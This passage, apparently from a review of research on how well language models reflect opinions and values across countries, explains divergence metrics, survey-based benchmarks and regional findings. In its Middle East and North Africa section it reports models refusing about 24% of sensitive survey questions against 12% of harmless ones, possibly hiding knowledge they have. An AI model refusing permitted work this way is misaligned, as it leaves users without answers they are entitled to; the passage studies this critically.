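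where the sum runs over the answer options i. D is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that limits how far preference tuning moves a model. Measuring both distributions against their average means that it doesn't matter which comes first, and it keeps the result finite when one side never chooses some option. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no answer in common.

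Suppose a model answers 95/5 and opinion in country A divides 60/40. The average is 77.5/22.5, so

D(P ‖ M) = 0.95 · log₂(0.95/0.775) + 0.05 · log₂(0.05/0.225) ≈ 0.171

D(Q ‖ M) = 0.60 · log₂(0.60/0.775) + 0.40 · log₂(0.40/0.225) ≈ 0.110

JSD ≈ ½ · (0.171 + 0.110) ≈ 0.14 bits

In country B, opinion splits 90/10, and the same calculation gives about 0.007 bits, roughly a twentieth as much. The most common answer is the same in both countries and in the model. A test that scores only the top answer would therefore give the model full marks for both countries, even though 40% of people in country A hold a view that the model gives 5%.

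Durmus and colleagues take the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, and subtract it from 1 to get a similarity score. Santurkar and colleagues chose a different measure because most survey options have an order. Their Wasserstein distance, W, is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. For a question with N options, the score is

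1 − W(P, Q) / (N − 1)

and a model's representativeness is the average of this score over all questions. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always "not at all". The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 bit for both models, since neither ever agrees with the population. The Wasserstein score is 0.67 for the model that is one step away and 0 for the one at the far end.

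| Measure, for a model that answers 95/5 | Country A (60/40) | Country B (90/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Same top answer as the model | Yes | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.14 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 1 − Wasserstein distance | 0.65 | 0.95 |

In tests on real models, comparing only top answers missed a difference that appeared when whole distributions were compared. Liu, Kaneko and Chu scored how close each model's top answer was to the top human answer on the scale. Token probabilities and stated percentages scored about the same, at 0.75 to 0.81. When the researchers compared whole distributions with the Wasserstein score, stated percentages reached 0.84 to 0.88 and token probabilities only 0.77 to 0.80.

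Even when whole distributions are compared, a model can easily match a population by accident if that population's opinions are evenly spread. With the survey shares given earlier, an uninformed model that gave 20% to each of the five answers on parental care would have a Wasserstein score of 0.86 for Mongolia but only about 0.60 for China, where nearly everyone agrees with the duty. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that the model OLMo-3.1-32B, by its stated percentages, was closer to Mongolia than to all but one of 66 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. They don't rule out that its answers really are close to Mongolian opinion, but they point out that Mongolian opinion is spread almost evenly across the answers. Researchers can guard against accidental matches by reporting what an even split would score for each country.

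### What the founding studies found

Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from 15 of Pew's American polls to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

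The pretrained models came closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's assistants leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. For Americans earning under $30,000, representativeness was 0.801 with the pretrained davinci model and 0.692 with the assistant text-davinci-003. For those earning $100,000 or more, it was 0.777 and 0.708. The assistant matched the richer group better than the poorer one, reversing the pretrained model's order, but the gap between the groups was small in both models, and the assistant matched both groups worse than the pretrained model did.

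The assistant scored badly largely because its answers hardly varied, typically with more than 99% of the probability on a single option. Santurkar and colleagues also compared its answers with an exaggerated version of each group's opinions, in which the most common answer received nearly all the probability. On this comparison, the assistant closely matched liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. A test that compared only the most common answers would have rated the assistant as highly representative of Democrats, even though its answers didn't reflect the disagreements among them.

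All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers poorly. Almost none of the raters that OpenAI described for InstructGPT were over 65, which may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation because the pretrained models also represented older people poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually helped a little, but did not close the gaps between groups. The findings held when the researchers reworded the prompts and reordered the options, although *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) shows that small changes in method can overturn conclusions of this kind.

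Durmus and colleagues assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions, with 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with both RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide the feedback. They asked the questions under three conditions.

With *default prompting*, the model received each question as the survey worded it. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but varied far less than human answers. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose in the surveys.

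*Cross-national prompting* asks the model how someone from a named country would respond. This moved the model's answers towards that country's, but sometimes overshot and produced a stereotype. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42% call it acceptable. By default, the model assigned "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked to answer as a Russian, it assigned 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable", and its explanation cited Orthodox Christian morality and traditional family values.

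*Linguistic prompting*, which meant asking the model the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, did not make its answers most similar to those of people in countries where those languages are spoken. Asked in Turkish whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protest, the model answered yes and defended free expression, while 57% of Turkish respondents wanted the government to be able to prevent it. Asked in English how a Turkish person would answer, it chose the Turkish majority's view. The model therefore had some information about Turkish opinion that the question in Turkish did not bring out.

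### Placing a model on the cultural map

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map condenses a society's values into one point on a chart. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based it on ten items from the World Values Survey. These cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, which national goals should come first, and which qualities children should learn.

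Answers to these items tend to be correlated. For instance, people who consider God very important are more likely to reject abortion. Principal component analysis uses these correlations to replace each person's ten answers with two numbers. It first puts the items on a common scale by subtracting each item's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most from person to person, then a second, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Varimax rotation then turns the two axes so that each item counts mainly towards one of them.

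The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important religious doctrine is in a society, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and indicates how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. This axis is meant to capture views on questions such as whether a daughter must look after her mother, though that question isn't one of the ten items.

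Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses and placed 107 countries and territories on it. The version published in 2024 adds five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers told each model to answer the ten items as "an average human being". They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0, so that the model gave its likeliest answer. They repeated this with ten descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew too early. They then standardised the answers with the human averages and standard deviations, applied the weights from the human analysis, and converted the two sums to the scale of the official map:

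x = 1.81 · (first component) + 0.38

y = 1.61 · (second component) − 0.01

A model's position is the average over the ten descriptions, and its match with a country is measured by the straight-line distance between their positions. All five models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. The models all leaned towards self-expression but varied on the secular axis, with no trend over time. Naming a country in the prompt shortened the distance for most countries. The default prompt asked for an average human being, so an accurate answer would have been near the middle of the world's population, and GPT-4o's position beside Finland is far from that.

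The map gives a quick picture of which way a model leans, but Tao and colleagues report that its two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten items. A point on the map also doesn't show how much people disagree. On a ten-point scale, a country where half the people say abortion is never justifiable and half say it always is has the same average as one where people split evenly between 5 and 6. And because the models gave only their most likely answers, this method would place a model that favors an answer 95% to 5% at the same point as one that favors it 60% to 40%.

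### Questions about local practices

To test whether a model knows how people in a society behave, which values surveys can't show, researchers write questions with right and wrong answers. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe customs from their own lives, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned each description into a question with four options, and the contributors revised the questions to make them harder for a model. Five people who held the nationality of the country or region, and had lived mainly there before the age of 18, then answered each question. The researchers kept only questions on which at least four of the five agreed, leaving 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions.

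The benchmark has an Easy version, which is ordinary multiple choice, and a Hard version, in which the model judges each of the four options true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time on Easy and 6.25% on Hard. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models tested, scored 89.6% on Easy and 61.4% on Hard, while people scored 92.4% on both. Multiple-choice options evidently contain clues to the answer, because Chiu and colleagues found that a program could score 40% on the Easy version without reading the questions, by picking the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name.

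The Hard version also shows when a model has reduced a practice to a stereotype. It has 142 questions with more than one correct answer, since people in China, for example, use both chopsticks and spoons. Models averaged 20.9% on those questions and 49.6% on the rest, while the gap for people was 6.1 points. But four in five people must agree on an answer, which screens out practices that vary within a country. If 60% of the population would endorse an answer, five randomly chosen people would reach the required agreement only about a third of the time. CulturalBench can therefore detect ignorance of widely shared customs, but it rarely detects ignorance of a minority's customs.

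A model may know a custom and still fail to apply it. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, test this with 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael eagerly clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable, with "yes", "no" or "neutral" as possible answers. The stories never mention a country. Instead, the researchers supply context at one of three levels:

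- only the country, here Egypt;
- the country and a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort;
- the specific rule, which is to leave a little food on the plate.

A model that fails when given only the country but succeeds when given the rule probably doesn't know the custom. A model that fails even with the rule has trouble applying it. Models of the time had both problems. GPT-4 scored 87.6% when given the rule, while two graduate students scored 95.6%. The three best models scored between 51% and 56% when given only the country.

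Part of the models' shortfall comes from the "neutral" label, which applies when a story has nothing to do with the stated rule. In one neutral story, set in Mexico, Alex shares a meal with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, while the rule concerns compliments about food. A model that answers "yes, that was acceptable" gets no credit, although few people would object to that answer. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their source, an Australian educational website called the Cultural Atlas, records only each country's dominant customs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the stories in English.

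### Open-ended answers and choices within a task

Users mostly get paragraphs from a model, not multiple-choice letters or one-word verdicts. Adilazuarda and colleagues call tests with fixed options "discriminative" and tests that examine free text "generative". Free text is difficult to grade, but it can reveal faults that no list of options would catch, such as an important topic that the model leaves out.

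In *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), the researchers had models write the replies of imaginary survey respondents. Another language model marked each reply as for or against a statement, and the researchers compared the share in favour with survey data. Automatic grading works well enough for sorting replies by side but is less reliable for judging cultural quality. In *DIWALI* (2025), a study of texts that models had adapted for Indian readers, language models rated the texts' cultural relevance about 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than human raters from India did. The researchers suspect the automatic judges gave too much credit for superficial changes, such as swapping in Indian names.

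Local people are better placed to notice such things, but they are expensive to recruit and often disagree. For *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), native speakers rated answers without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement scores on sociocultural alignment ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers say finding these raters was one of the hardest parts of the work. *CuBEs* (2026) recruited at least five people from each of 12 cultures and gave each person 31 conversations to judge. That required at least 1,860 judgements, but five people can't represent the range of opinion in India or Nigeria.

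Other tests give a model a choice that involves a value without asking about the value directly. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the values models state with the actions they select, for 56 values in 12 countries. For GPT-4o mini, the two were close on most values but differed noticeably on "independent" and "choosing own goals". Those are the values most relevant to a daughter deciding whether to take in her mother, so a questionnaire could be a poor guide to the advice she would get.

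People don't always act on their stated values either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a values questionnaire and a set of everyday dilemmas. For both models and people, their questionnaire answers only weakly matched their choices in the dilemmas. A fair test of a model's choices therefore needs a record of what people chose in the same situations, and no programme on the scale of the World Values Survey collects one. The models' choices in the dilemmas also correlated almost perfectly with one another, while the people's choices differed widely.

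## Whose opinions and values do models reflect, and whose do they miss?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that models describe American opinion better than opinion in Egypt, Myanmar or Bangladesh, but they agree much less about the countries in between. Some supposedly neglected populations get high scores, some Western ones get low scores, and there is hardly any evidence for large parts of the world.

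### The best and worst fits worldwide

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* covers the most countries. It compares eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with answers to 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries and regions. In the main test, the researchers asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option, without naming a country. They then compared those percentages with each country's answers using the Wasserstein score.

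GPT-5 had the best average score, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Across the models, fit was good for the United States, Canada, Chile, Thailand, Slovakia and Mongolia, and poor for Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt.

The high scores for Thailand, Slovakia and Mongolia need explaining, because these are hardly dominant cultures. The researchers averaged the answers of all the countries and measured how close each country was to this world average. Someone who knew only the average could describe a country with typical opinions quite well. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to American opinion as the world average was, and closer than the average to opinion in several other rich countries. It was further away than the average for most countries, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia. Aya-23, GPT-3.5 and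 DeepSeek-V3 were not closer than the average for any country.

A second worldwide study applied a similar check to models that knew which country they were meant to represent. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told five American and five Chinese models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The questions came from the Values Survey Module, a 24-item questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It scores societies on six dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. The models gave nearly the same profile for every country, close to the middle of each scale. India looked very well represented, but only because Indian scores are also near the middle. To correct for this, the researchers calculated

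deviation ratio = (country's distance from the global average) / (model's distance from the country)

A ratio above 1 means that the model described the country better than the global average would have. Only five countries had ratios above 1: the United States (1.99), Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), India (1.02) and Spain (1.02). France was just below at 0.96, and the lowest ratios were Portugal's (0.62) and Bangladesh's (0.59). The ratio rose with a country's GDP and with the amount of web content in its main language, but the United States is so far ahead on all three measures that it may account for much of the correlation.

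Models can also give users in Western countries advice that doesn't match local values. Jeripity Venkata reports that advice to German users on family and work dilemmas was 0.68 points more individualist than German survey answers. The gap for India was only slightly larger, at 0.82.

*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger differences, and here Portugal is near the top. It uses PRISM, a collection of user feedback on conversations with chatbots. For each user, GPT-4o wrote questions with one answer that suited the user's stated preferences and one that did not. Five models then produced new answers, and three language models judged whether these suited the user. Depending on the model, the success rate ranged from 82.9% to 94.9% for users born in Portugal and from 72.5% to 98.0% for those born in Indonesia. It ranged from 5.6% to 27.8% for Brazil, from 0%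 to 44.4% for Kenya, and from 0% to 5.6% for Honduras.

The percentages for Brazil, Kenya and Honduras probably each come from a single person. The benchmark has 23,763 items from 1,396 users, or about 17 per user, and all the percentages given for the three countries are multiples of one eighteenth. Liang and colleagues warn that some countries have few users and that the results do not describe national populations. The preferences also concern the qualities of an answer, such as creativity, fluency, factuality and safety, so a user who dislikes flowery prose can get a low score without any disagreement about family, religion or politics.

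Models may also fit some periods better than others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* used 75 questions from the World Values Survey that appeared in each of its last three waves, and found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the latest one. But the researchers looked only at countries that each model fitted about as well as the world average did. They chose these countries using the latest wave, which probably favours that wave.

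### Religion and institutions in Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories: India, Sri Lanka, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Vietnam, Cambodia, Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers asked each question in English and in one or more local languages, using human translations, and measured the token probabilities. They conclude that models generally match public opinion on broad social issues but consistently misrepresent religious views, especially those of minorities.

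The scores support a weaker conclusion. These are the representativeness scores, with questions grouped by keyword:

| Subject of the question | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Other non-religious subjects | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| Demographic subjects, such as age, gender and education | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini both scored about 5 points lower on religion than on politics, but neither had its lowest score on religion. Shankar and colleagues compare religion with a "non-religious" score of 95.2% for GPT-4o mini and 94.6% for Gemini. Those are the scores for politics alone, and an average over all non-religious questions would have to be lower. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, both models did very slightly better on religious questions than on the rest.

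The open models seem to have had more trouble with religion. Llama 3.2's divergence from Taiwanese opinion on religious questions was above 0.8 in both English and Chinese, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. But this version of Llama has only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. On a Thai benchmark that covers religion, the royal family and everyday customs, GPT-4o mini averaged 8.1 out of 10 and Gemini 7.5, with GPT-4o scoring the answers.

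Larger models capture broad differences in religiosity between countries well. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions, in seven languages, to Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. When the researchers asked how someone from a named country would answer, every model's answers on religion were among those that improved most. GPT-5.4 ranked the countries by religiosity in roughly the right order, placing Egypt, Jordan and Morocco well above the world average and China, Canada and Britain well below it.

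Trust in institutions was much harder to estimate. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated the trust that Indians report and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents express. It also placed several low-trust countries closer to the middle. People who write about Jordan and Britain often mention that Jordan is more religious, whereas confidence in courts or elections is a less familiar national trait. That may also help reconcile the two studies, because Pew's Asian surveys cover religion in much more detail than the World Values Survey does.

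### Refusals and wrong answers in the Middle East and North Africa

Egypt and Libya are near the bottom of the worldwide ranking, and a study of their region gives some idea of why. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, a regional poll. They covered 16 countries, including Iran and Turkey, and asked the questions in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish. Their score compares a model's answer with a country's average answer and equals 1 when the two match.

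Of the 864 questions, 29 concerned subjects that developers often train models to treat cautiously, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality. When models answered these questions, they averaged 0.690, which was worse than on less sensitive subjects. Algeria had the lowest score, at 0.532, and Palestine the highest, at 0.731.

The models refused to answer 23.9% of the sensitive questions, compared with 12.4% of harmless ones about matters such as the importance of family. A test that scores only the answers would not count these refusals. They were most common for Palestine, at 35%, even though the models' answers were most accurate there.

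Zahraei and colleagues also examined the probabilities models gave to the answer options when they refused to answer. These were slightly closer to the survey averages than the answers models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690). The researchers infer that training models to refuse often hides knowledge they have. But the difference is small, and the average gap did not hold on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. On nine of the original 29 questions, most of them about gender equality, the models answered readily and were wrong, so refusals can't explain those errors.

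Gender is a weak point in other regions too. In the ten countries Jeripity Venkata studied, none of them in this region, the models' advice was furthest from local survey answers when the dilemma concerned a woman's career after marriage (1.85 points too individualist) or an arranged marriage (1.78). The models were not too individualist on every subject, and were slightly more deferential than the surveys would predict on whether to challenge a manager.

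Scores for "Arab values" can hide large differences between neighbouring countries. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) describes a dataset whose preferred answers treat alcohol as strictly prohibited in Saudi Arabia and Libya, permitted in certain venues in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, and subject to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. According to the same dataset, couples should avoid holding hands in public in Egypt and Syria, but doing so is acceptable in Lebanon and urban Tunisia. A model that had learned a single norm for all Arab countries would give bad advice to users in some of them.

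### Sub-Saharan Africa

The evidence here is thin. Jeripity Venkata, Wedgwood and colleagues, and Sukiennik and colleagues each included one country from the region, and each chose a different one.

Nigeria had the largest gap in Jeripity Venkata's study, but he tested the country only in English. Tanzania ranked 16th of 20 in Sukiennik and colleagues' study, with a ratio of 0.69, so the global average would have described Tanzanians better than the models did.

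The results for Kenya are more encouraging. When Wedgwood and colleagues named the country, Kenya was among those for which the models' answers improved most. Doing so for Britain, Canada and the United States moved GPT-5.4 only 0.010 to 0.025 closer to the survey on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because its default answers needed less correction. The models evidently have some usable information about Kenyan opinion, but the comparison included only Kenyans interviewed in English, who may well have more schooling than other Kenyans.

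The World Values Survey doesn't allow a much wider test, since its latest wave includes only four countries in the region. These studies don't show whether models are as inaccurate about Ghana or Senegal as they are about Nigeria.

### Latin America

Chile's high score in the worldwide ranking suggests that Latin America isn't uniformly neglected. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) adds a further complication. It compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants in an earlier psychological study, who had rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that bind people together, such as friendliness and guilt, while European Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that assert independence, such as pride and anger.

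The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. Each answered every question 190 times as a person from Mexico, Chile or the United States, in Spanish for Mexico and Chile. All six reproduced the Latin American pattern and got the European American one wrong, although the training data surely contain far more text by and about European Americans.

The models favoured the emotions that bind people together whichever group they were representing, so this result doesn't show that they understand Latin Americans better. A general habit of sounding warm would have produced it too. That habit could not pass a test that asked which group is more expressive overall. Only Mistral and Qwen correctly chose Latin Americans on that test, while three models gave the opposite answer and GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

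Models may also miss the tone people use when answering ordinary questions. *Advancing Equitable AI* (Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo, 2025) took questions from Latin American forums on Reddit, such as how corruption affects societies in the region, and compared the answers of six models with those of 12 Latin Americans. Software scored the tone of the answers from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The median human score was −0.85 in one set and −0.96 in another. ChatGPT's median was 0.998 and Llama 2's was 0.992, while Grok's, at −0.76, was much closer to the human scores.

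A cheerful answer about corruption could easily seem wrong to people who live with it. But nine of the 12 respondents were men, all were between 18 and 35, and together they answered only 54 questions. Four of the six models were old open ones with 7 billion parameters. The study's overall score for "cultural expressiveness" is also flawed because it rises with the number of Latin American keywords in an answer. ChatGPT used these words nearly five times as often as the people in the first set of answers did, so a model can score higher by mentioning the region more than its inhabitants do.

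### Minorities and Indigenous peoples

None of these newer studies breaks down opinion in another country as finely as Santurkar and colleagues did for 60 groups in the United States. Much of the evidence on minorities concerns how models describe them, not whether models reflect their opinions.

The finding about religious minorities in *Mind the Gap* is based on IndiBias, a benchmark of stereotypes in India. Shankar and colleagues had GPT-4o mini choose the more plausible of two scenarios about religious groups. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses, and subtracted each group's rating for positive scenarios from its rating for negative ones. A positive difference means that the model found negative descriptions of the group more plausible than positive ones.

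The difference was 28.9 points for Shia Muslims, 23.3 for Sunni Muslims, 16.8 for Jains and 16.5 for Parsis, compared with −13.0 for Hindus. But it was also negative for Sikhs (−9.3) and Christians (−5.0), who are minorities in India, and for Sufis (−10.1). If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, a 29-point lead means winning about 54% of contests, so even the largest of these biases is modest.

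The wording of the task also matters. When Shankar and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini which of two sentences about religion was more socially acceptable, it avoided the stereotype about 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided it only about 68% of the time, partly because it often gave no valid answer. A model can evidently pick the acceptable sentence in one test and still rate a hostile description as plausible in another.

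Direct evidence on opinion is limited. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* also grouped survey respondents by religion, and DeepSeek-R1 matched the opinions of most religious groups less closely than the baseline did. The exception was Jewish respondents, whose opinions it matched about as well. In DiverValue-Bench, most models satisfied the preferences of non-binary users from Western countries in only 46% to 66% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed about 79%, the same as its average for all users, so the shortfall isn't inevitable. Liang and colleagues caution, however, that the smallest groups in their sample are too small to support conclusions about populations. All five models scored 0% for East Asian users over 65, which more likely reflects the preferences of one or two unusual people than those of their generation.

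For Indigenous peoples, the surveys used to evaluate models are a large part of the problem. In its latest wave, the World Values Survey used only Spanish questionnaires in Bolivia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Peru, where millions of people speak Quechua, Aymara, Nahuatl or a Mayan language. People who speak little Spanish are therefore likely to be missing from the national averages that researchers compare models with. Mora-Reyes and colleagues name Quechua and Nahuatl among the languages that AI development neglects, but they report no tests in either. How well models reflect Indigenous opinion is unknown, and a good score for Peru or Mexico provides almost no evidence about it.

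### Does the lean follow the developer's country?

If developers simply passed on the values of their own country, Chinese models should fit Chinese opinion better than American models do. In the worldwide survey comparison, they did not. These are the scores for China when the researchers asked in English and named no country:

| Model | Developer's country | Score for China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.835 |
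| Qwen2.5 | China | 0.827 |
| Llama 3 | United States | 0.824 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 0.815 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.795 |

All eight models in the study, including these six, fitted Germany better than China. Sukiennik and colleagues, using Hofstede's questionnaire, similarly found that both the American and the Chinese models matched the United States better than China. The Chinese models represented Americans more accurately than the American models did, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese.

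*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) extends the comparison to Europe and the Arab world. On the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, models from the United States, the European Union and China all landed near Western populations. AceGPT, which a Saudi–Chinese project built for Arabic, did not move towards Arab values. The researchers suspect that the survey causes part of this pattern, because they asked every model its ten questions in English.

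Two other studies did find national differences. One, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), reports that Western models prioritize autonomy and Chinese models prioritize harmony. The workshop paper is only four pages long, and its abstract gives no numbers.

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating site. Each statement had a score from −2 to +2 on one or more of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, which counts as rejecting hierarchy, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.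 On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do.

That result comes only from statements on which the two groups gave different answers. Disagreeing with a statement counts as the opposite of agreeing with it, so leaving out the statements they answered alike pushes the groups to opposite ends of the scale, however similar they are overall. But the selection doesn't determine which group ends up at which end. If the six dimensions were independent, all six would point the right way by chance only one time in 64, so there is probably some real national difference on the disputed statements.

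The pattern largely disappears when all the relevant statements count. The average scores below come from prompts in English for the American models and in Chinese for the Chinese ones:

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 (US) | Llama 3 (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Qwen 2.5 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of hierarchy | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
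| Achievement and fixed gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

DeepSeek scores within 0.2 points of Llama on every dimension except individualism, and GPT-4.1 is closer to Qwen than to Llama on four of the six dimensions. Negru and colleagues describe DeepSeek as an outlier and suggest that its developers may have had international users in mind. They still conclude that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. The evidence for this is weak, because the comparison includes only two models from each country and one of the Chinese models is so close to an American one.

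These results fit better with a lean that most models share, with smaller differences between developers on particular issues. Overlapping training data would help explain this shared lean, since Chinese developers also train on large amounts of English text. A Chinese model may still follow Chinese norms on some subjects, but a government or company can't assume a model will suit its population just because of where the developer is based.

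### Whether stronger models fit better

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and several studies relied on GPT-4o mini or open models with about 7 billion parameters. Their exact scores are therefore a poor guide to current assistants, though comparisons between model generations give some idea of the trend.

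*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that OpenAI's newer models align better with opinion in both Germany and China. Germany's score rose from 0.799 with GPT-3.5 to 0.847 with GPT-4 and 0.883 with GPT-5, while China's rose from 0.782 to 0.815 and then 0.835. Germany gained more at each step, which widened the gap from about 0.02 to 0.05, so models may improve for everyone while serving them less equally.

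Results from the Middle East and North Africa are more favourable to newer models. Among the 26 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested, GPT-5 was the most accurate on sensitive questions and refused them hardly more often than harmless ones.

GPT-5.4 was almost the best of Wedgwood and colleagues' four models at predicting how people in a named country would answer a survey. But in Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, its advice was 0.92 points more individualist than local survey answers, the largest gap of the three models he tested. The gap was 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three on most general benchmarks.

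## What do models get wrong about less documented cultures, and what does it do to users?

Models that misstate people's religious views may also lack information about how people in Kerala cook biryani, or generate little about Mogadishu besides civil war. Researchers have tested models for missing information and distorted portrayals, but know much less about how either affects users.

### American questions in 42 languages

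Developers have often tested models' knowledge in languages other than English by translating MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The translated questions still cover the same subjects, so a model tested in Yoruba has to answer questions about who votes in American elections.

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators review 2,850 questions from the MMLU exam, 50 from each subject, and judge whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. The researchers call the 28% of questions that required it culturally sensitive and the rest culturally agnostic. One sensitive question concerns the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American phrase for a small family firm. Among the labels for culture, 86.5% were Western, and about three quarters of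 the Western ones referred to the United States. South Asia accounted for 4.0% and the Middle East for 2.7%.

The researchers then assembled the exam in 42 languages. Professional translators or native speakers worked on 25 of the versions, and software alone produced 16. Singh and colleagues tested fourteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ranked them on the whole annotated sample and then on each part separately. They report that the rankings shifted by an average of 3.7 positions on the culturally agnostic questions and 7.3 on the culturally sensitive ones.

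Those averages must be totals for all 14 models in a language, because no single model moved more than three places in the languages with human translations. So the average model moved about half a place on the sensitive questions. Some changes would still matter to a buyer. In Hindi and Chinese, GPT-4o gained a place and Claude lost one.
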